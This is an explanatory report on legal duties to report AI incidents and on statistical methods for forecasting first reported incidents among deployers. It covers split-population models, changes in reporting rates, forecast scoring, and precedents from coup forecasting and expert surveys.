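Laws could eventually create the independent record that most uses of AI lack, but so far the legal duties that cover AI in general have produced almost nothing outside researchers can use.

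| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Status | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Originally due to apply from August 2026; delay to high-risk rules proposed | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force | No duty to publish reports |
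| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | Starts in 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
| California DMV rules | Companies with driverless-car permits | Collisions | Extended to all permits in April 2026 | Collision reports |
| US federal crash order | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | Certain crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles | Since 2021; extension requested in March 2026 | Crash data |

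Article 73 imposes the broadest of the general reporting duties. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. A separate article requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that these reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a researcher should check whether Article 73 covers a given type of system before treating any date as the start of the duty.

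The California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers. A hospital, bank or shop that uses AI has no duty under either. As of May 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework* found no other jurisdiction with a duty specific to AI incidents. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, though this duty is narrower than one to report harm.

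Road vehicles have much better data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires crash reports under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies with driverless vehicles reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. The federal data since 2021 include 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. In a March 2026 notice, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years, with changes.

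California broadened its own rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report crashes involving commercial services as well as test vehicles, even if the federal order lapses. The California DMV states in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies must also report miles travelled, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, with some provisions phased in over the following months.

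The official record previously left out stuck vehicles, which the DMV knew about only from social media and news reports. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority warned that the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice. A company operating mainly at night could therefore have looked more reliable than one operating during the day.

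### When a new duty changes the record

A new duty can change r from one day to the next, partway through a record. If incidents recur, an at-risk deployer has its first reported incident at rate r₀λ before the change and r₁λ after it. For a deployer that started c years before the duty took effect, the chance of still having no reported incident at a later time t is

exp(−λ[r₀c + r₁(t − c)])

Suppose at-risk deployers average one incident every two years, and a new law raises r, the probability that an incident is reported, from 0.2 to 0.8. An at-risk deployer that started three years before the law would have a 61% chance of reaching year five with no reported incident without the law, and a 33% chance with it. Five years without a report is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the law was in force for the last two.

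A model that leaves out the change in r will misestimate the at-risk share. When r rises, first reports stop slowing or even speed up, and the model may estimate that every deployer is at risk. When r falls, first reports slow, as they would if few at-risk deployers were left. Reporting duties can also shrink. Consumer Reports criticised an amended version of the federal order that no longer requires reports of many crashes in which a car with driver assistance had to be towed away. A drop in reported crashes after that amendment would not mean that cars had become safer.

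A fall in reporting could explain the whole drop in the invented record's rate of first reports, from 0.042 a year to 0.023. If all 60 deployers had started on the same day and a rule change two and a half years later had cut r by 45%, we would expect the same drop even with every deployer at risk. This explanation fits the nine dates slightly better than the split model does, with a log-likelihood of −39.36 against −39.52.

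The two explanations can be separated when deployers started on different dates. If some had deployed one year before the rule changed and others four years before, a change in reporting would affect all of them in the same month, while a shrinking at-risk group would show up at the same number of years after deployment, and so in different months. This is a good reason to record calendar dates as well as years since deployment, and to let the rate change on the date of any new reporting duty.

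A sudden change can put an upper limit on r, as can a comparison of places with strong and weak newspapers. If a sector goes from 3 reported incidents a year to 12 in the year after a law, while the systems, the amount of use and the definition of an incident stay the same, r was at most a quarter under the old rules. An estimate of how many firms comply with the law would turn that limit into an estimate of r itself.

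None of this works if the new reports stay confidential. An incident reported only to a European regulator or to California's emergency services office leaves r unchanged for anyone who relies on public databases. The regulators, however, could measure r directly for the incidents that companies report by counting how many of them appear in the public databases.

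## Making forecasts and testing them against simpler models

In the invented record, 51 deployers reached year five without a reported incident. To forecast how many of them will have one within a given period, a researcher uses the earlier formula to calculate the probability for one deployer, then multiplies it by 51.

| Time after year five | Split model | Varying rates | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
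| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 10 years | 4.8 | 8.0 | 14.3 |

The forecasts differ by less than one incident for the next year, but by more than nine over ten years. Under the exponential split model, only 5.7 of the 51 deployers are still at risk, so the forecast total can never exceed 5.7. Under the ordinary model, all 51 are at risk and the total keeps climbing. The forecast from the varying-rates model, in which every deployer is at risk but some far more than others, falls between these two.

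The nine incidents fit all three models about equally well, so we cannot tell from them which column to use. New data would help only slowly. The researcher could wait five more years, then pick the split model if five or fewer of the 51 have had a first incident and the ordinary model if six or more have. This rule would pick the wrong model 13% of the time if the fitted split model were exactly true, and 20% of the time if the fitted ordinary model were true.

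### From a single number to a range

A forecast of 3.5 incidents in five years needs a range, and most of its width comes from not knowing the model's parameters or even which model is right.

Even if the split model's estimates were exactly correct, chance alone would make the five-year total range from 1 to 7 in about nine cases out of ten.

The estimates are very imprecise, though. The expected five-year total runs from about 0.3 to 13 across the pairs of at-risk share and rate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. To turn this into a range for the forecast, the researcher draws pairs at random, favouring those that fit well, and simulates the 51 deployers once for each pair. The draws also require a prior. One that is uniform on the at-risk share and on the logarithm of the rate gives a mean of about 5.5 incidents and a 90% range of 1 to 11. The mean is higher than 3.5 because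 many of the plausible pairs have a large at-risk share.

The last thing to account for is the choice of model, and the simplest way is to run some of the simulations with a rival model. The record gives little reason to prefer either model, so it is reasonable to weight them equally by running half the simulations with each.

| Uncertainty included | Mean over five years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
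| Chance only, split model | 3.5 | 1 to 7 |
| Chance and parameters, split model | 5.5 | 1 to 11 |
| Chance, parameters and model | 6.7 | 1 to 13 |

The range in the last row, 1 to 13, is the one to publish. It is too wide for a regulator to plan around very precisely, but the other ranges are narrower only because they leave out some of the uncertainty.

Even this range assumes that reporting stays the same. The new law considered earlier doubles the reporting probability at year five. If incidents recur, it would raise the forecast for the next year to about 1.8 under the split model and 3.2 under the ordinary model. For a one-year forecast, doubling the reporting probability matters slightly more than the choice of model. A forecaster who sees a one in four chance of such a law can take a weighted average of the forecasts with and without it, which gives 1.2 under the split model. Publishing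 both forecasts is more useful, because readers will soon know whether the law has passed.

### Simpler models on the same record

The most basic rival is a constant rate with a gamma prior. A gamma prior for a rate works like a small amount of imaginary data: a incidents in b deployer-years. After observing d incidents in T deployer-years, the researcher's estimate of the rate is

(a + d) / (b + T)

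With a prior worth one incident in 20 deployer-years, the estimated rate for the invented record is 10/294, or 0.034 per deployer-year, with a 90% interval from 0.018 to 0.053. The forecast is 1.7 first incidents next year and 7.9 over five years, with a 90% range of 3 to 14 for the five-year total. The prior barely changes the estimate here, but it helps when a record has fewer incidents. For a sector with no incidents in 100 deployer-years, the estimated rate would be 1/120, whereas maximum likelihood would give zero.

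Another model to compare is rare-event logistic regression on yearly rows. The invented record has 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1 first incidents in its five years. If the yearly chance is constant, the forecast is almost the same as the ordinary duration model's. Adding years since deployment as a covariate makes the fitted chance fall by about 18% a year, and the forecast drops to 0.9 first incidents next year and 3.1 over five years. These figures are close to the split model's, although the regression has no immune group. If the decline continued forever, only about five more deployers would ever have an incident, so a falling trend has much the same effect as an immune group. The trend is very uncertain. Its coefficient is −0.195 with a standard error of 0.25, so the yearly chance might be rising. With nine incidents, the Firth correction would change these forecasts much less than leaving out the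 trend would.

Count models forecast the total for each period without distinguishing individual deployers. The usual choice is a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the count equals its mean. Incidents often cluster, which makes the variance larger than the mean. The variance of California's monthly collision counts was more than twice their mean, so they need a negative binomial model, which extends the Poisson to allow for extra variance. For the invented record, the simplest Poisson forecast is the past average of 1.8 a year, or nine over five years. This is a little too high because it doesn't account for the nine deployers that have already had their first incident.

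| Model | Next year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a yearly trend | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Exponential split | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Constant rate, maximum likelihood | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| Constant rate with gamma prior | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Poisson average | 1.8 | 9.0 |

Count models have a great advantage for AI incidents because they don't need a list of the deployers without incidents. They can also include repeat incidents at the same deployer. However, they do not predict which deployer will have the next incident.

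### Testing on later years

A forecast has to be tested on data from after the period used to fit the model. In the spduration guide, Beger and colleagues advise withholding the last few years as a block instead of removing random rows. With random rows, a model could be fitted to a deployer's 2025 data and then used to "predict" the same deployer's outcome in 2024.

The researcher has to cut the training data before labelling any deployer as at risk. For the test data, the researcher builds the clocks from the full history before cutting, because otherwise a deployer that had gone four years without a reported incident would start the test period with its clock at zero. Beger and colleagues do this with their data on coups, training on the years before 1996 and testing on the rest.

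For AI incidents, the cut between training and test data should fall on a calendar date rather than at a certain age of deployment, because a new law or a new model reaches every deployer at once. The training data should also come from a copy of the database saved on that date. Today's copy includes incidents that happened before the cut but were reported later, which a forecaster at the time could not have used.

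If all 60 deployers in the invented record had started on the same day, a researcher could have refitted the models each year and forecast the next one:

| Data up to | Estimated at-risk share | Split forecast | Ordinary forecast | First incidents that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Year 4 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 |

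For the first three years, incidents had not yet begun to become less frequent, so the split model estimated the at-risk share at 1 and gave the same forecasts as the ordinary model. The forecasts differ only in the last row, where the split model is closer by a third of an incident.

### Scoring the forecasts

Two scores are standard for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability for deployer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it had an incident and 0 if not. The Brier score, which Ward et al. (2013) use for forecasts of conflict, is the average squared error:

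(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower values are better for both scores. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more severely, and it is infinite if a deployer has an incident after a forecast of zero. A model that treated every censored deployer as immune would forecast zero for all 51, so an incident at any one of them would make its score infinite.

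Brier scores for rare events need a benchmark, because a forecast can score well without any skill. If 2% of deployers have an incident, forecasting 2% for everyone scores about 0.02, where 0 is perfect. The natural benchmark is this base rate, calculated from the training years only. Without covariates, the ordinary model forecasts the base rate, so a split model has to beat that forecast to justify its extra parameter.

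One year of results for the 51 deployers would be a poor basis for choosing between the two models. Each deployer's chance of an incident in the sixth year is 1.9% under the split model and 3.2% under the ordinary model. The split model scores better on both measures if at most one deployer has an incident, and the ordinary model scores better if two or more do. The split model would therefore score better about half the time even if the ordinary model were exactly right, while the ordinary model would score better about a quarter of the time if the split model were right.

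A separate test is whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the deployers given a 5% chance of an incident have one. The easiest check is to add up all the probabilities and compare the sum with the number of incidents. For this check to have an 80% chance of detecting forecasts that are twice as high as they should be, the probabilities have to add up to about 23. Under the ordinary model, the sum for the 51 deployers would not reach 23 even over ten years, so a test of calibration has to pool several sectors or countries.

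Some common measures convert each probability into an alarm or no alarm, so their results depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one model of conflict onset in Ward et al. correctly predicted 2 of 33 onsets with no false alarms. At 0.05, it correctly predicted 21, with 508 false alarms. Neither threshold is wrong, but the researcher has to choose one before seeing the test results.

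### Forecasts of irregular leadership changes

The closest precedent for forecasting rare events with split-population models is *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, the study of coups and revolts. Beger and colleagues had about 26,000 country-months of data but only 45 events, a rate of roughly 0.17%.

Beger and colleagues built seven split-population models, each based on one explanation, such as protest, inflation or unrest in neighbouring countries. They fitted the models to data from March 2001 to December 2009, then used data from January 2010 to April 2012 to set each model's weight in a combined forecast. The weighting method, ensemble Bayesian model averaging, favours models that predicted well in the second period and also those whose predictions differ from the rest. They then tested the combined forecast on data from May 2012 to March 2014.

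The model based on unrest in neighbouring countries received 68% of the weight, an internal conflict model received 29%, and the other five shared the remaining 3%. These weights are based on about a dozen events, all that the calibration period contained.

The test period had eight events in 3,772 country-months. Beger and colleagues report an AUC of 0.839 for the combined forecast and between 0.726 and 0.820 for the seven separate models. The AUC is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen country-month with an event above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

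With only eight events, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for 0.839 at about 0.67 to 1, and the scores of all seven separate models fall inside it. The ranking also changes when months are grouped into years. The protest model, which had less than 1% of the weight, then scores 0.986, compared with 0.959 for the combined forecast. It caught seven of the eight events with two false alarms, while the combined forecast caught four with five false alarms. The protest model may have been the best, or it may just have suited those eight events.

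In the monthly test, the combined forecast raised 27 alarms, of which two were correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 7%. It predicted two of the eight events, so its recall, the share of events predicted, was 25%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 65%. Its accuracy was 99.2%, but a forecast that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.8%.

Beger and colleagues also report a precision of about 50%, counting an alarm as correct if it came within six months of an event. This looser definition is sensible for a six-month forecast. However, the 50% is for the whole period from 2001 to 2014, most of which they had used to build the models, and the recall over that period was only 9%. No single test produced both a recall of 25% and a precision of 50%. They also chose the alarm threshold separately for each period to get the best results there, so even the test figures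 make the models look somewhat better than they are.

Beger and colleagues compare the combined forecast only with the seven split-population models, which doesn't show whether splitting the population improves forecasts. An ordinary duration model fitted to the same data might have done as well. Schmidt and Witte provide better evidence for the split because they compared models with and without it on prison data.

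### What happened in 2014 and 2015

The forecast for April to September 2014 put Ukraine first, with a 28% chance of an irregular change, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (19%), Yemen (10%), Egypt (7%) and Thailand (6%). The probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, so the forecast implied roughly one change among them.

Thailand's Constitutional Court removed the prime minister on 7 May 2014, and the army staged a coup on 22 May. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the forecasters' own blog, presents their forecast as a success. The version it describes ranked Thailand fourth, with a 9% chance of change. A reader pointed out that this meant a 91% chance of no change, and that regular readers of The Economist could probably have drawn up a similar list of countries.

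Beger replied that low probabilities are normal for rare events and that 9% was 50 times the base rate. That compares a six-month forecast with a one-month rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's chance was about nine times the average, or six times in the later version. That is still useful, but the reader's objection remains unanswered until somebody scores the list against one made by hand.

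Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that they issued a new six-month forecast every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks after the forecast period began. The 2014 forecast had been about five weeks late.

The forecast for January to June 2015 missed Yemen, where President Hadi resigned in January and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) examines why. The forecasters expected half of all changes to occur in seven listed countries, and three-quarters in a longer list of 32. Yemen had ranked third in mid-2014 but was 33rd in this forecast, apparently one place too low for the longer list.

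The forecasters found that Yemen ranked high only when they used the 2014 versions of the models, started the data in 2001 instead of the 1990s, and kept some suspicious values for the share of the population excluded from power. The source data for that variable ended in 2010, and the software that filled in later years had raised Yemen's figure from zero to about 0.2. When the forecasters carried the last real value forward instead, Yemen's ranking fell, so a data error had helped produce the better-looking forecast.

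Far fewer news stories from the 1990s were available in digital form, so a model could easily treat growth in the number of stories as growth in unrest. The forecasters included the total number of recorded events each month as a correction, but doubted that it was good enough. Incident databases have the same problem, since the number of articles about AI has grown enormously for reasons other than harm.

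The models picked up part of the crisis. After protests in August 2014, Yemen rose to ninth in the September forecasts, then fell again before the president resigned. Predictive Heuristics concludes that the miss gave no reason to change the models fundamentally, and that with so few events it is hard to make an improvement that still holds when the data change slightly.

Forecasters of AI incidents would have less to work with. The full list of countries is known, and coups rarely go unreported. Beger and colleagues could choose from about 200 covariates, many of them updated monthly, and could date each country's previous irregular change as far back as 1955. A country can also have repeated events (Guinea-Bissau had four in the period), so its past helps to predict its future, whereas a deployer can have only one first incident. Even with these advantages and 45 events, Beger and colleagues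 produced monthly alarms that were mostly false.

### Forecasts of AI incident counts

Existing forecasts of AI incidents are of totals. In November 2025 a small team fitted a Poisson regression to yearly counts from the AI Incident Database, allowing growth to speed up from 2021. Their 90% range for 2030 was roughly 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, with a median of 1,902. They describe this range as six to eleven times the 2025 figure of 215. But their table lists 215 as the count for 2024 and 302 as the forecast for 2025, so the range is about four to eight times the 2025 figure.

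They tested the method by forecasting each of three past years from the data before it:

| Year | Poisson forecast | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The Poisson model's average error was 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The simple rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the Poisson model's lower average error is due entirely to 2024, when the simple rule forecast 160 incidents.

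Its uncertainty ranges are harder to trust. The team adjusted their width until all three past years fell inside, so those years cannot be used to test the ranges. Relative to the counts, the one-year ranges were on average more than twice as wide as the range for 2030, even though uncertainty should grow further into the future. The method also prevents the forecast total from falling, so it could not predict a decline in a year when editors had less time or newspapers lost interest.

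The median forecast for 2026 was 438 incidents. Nobody can check it properly until the year is over and late reports have come in. The database's total of 1,460 in spring 2026 is not much help in checking it, because editors keep adding incidents from earlier years. The team had 215 incidents for 2024, for example, while another count from the same database gives 233.

The OECD's monitor is more up to date, but it includes hazards and covers far more news, so its counts neither confirm nor contradict the forecast. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards in the spring, about 17,991 in late September and about 19,660 on 5 December. Since late September it has added about 25 entries a day, or 438 in less than three weeks. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in counts may come from increased coverage of AI.

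A forecast of a count therefore has to name the database, the category and the date on which somebody will check the figure. The drug company Roche did this well in a February 2026 question on Good Judgment Open (2026), a public forecasting site. The company asked how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD would record from February to May, and specified which menu setting and chart would decide the answer. A Poisson or negative binomial model could have forecast this total, but a split-population model could not, because the total includes repeat incidents and is not tied to a specified list of firms.

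### Asking experts

Expert panels are most useful where the record has no events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a much rarer event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

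The panel also estimated when such an event would come, assuming it does happen. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Together, the panel's two answers form a split-population forecast, with a probability that the event ever happens and a distribution for how soon. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035, though a product of medians is only a rough guide to what a typical expert would say.

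These answers cannot replace a forecast of first reported incidents, which are far more common and usually far less serious. But a researcher could ask people who inspect or insure AI systems the same two questions: what share of deployers like these will ever have a reported incident, and how long will it take half of those to have one? The second answer would supply the prior on timing that the invented record needs most, and the researcher could check the experts' guesses against later incidents.
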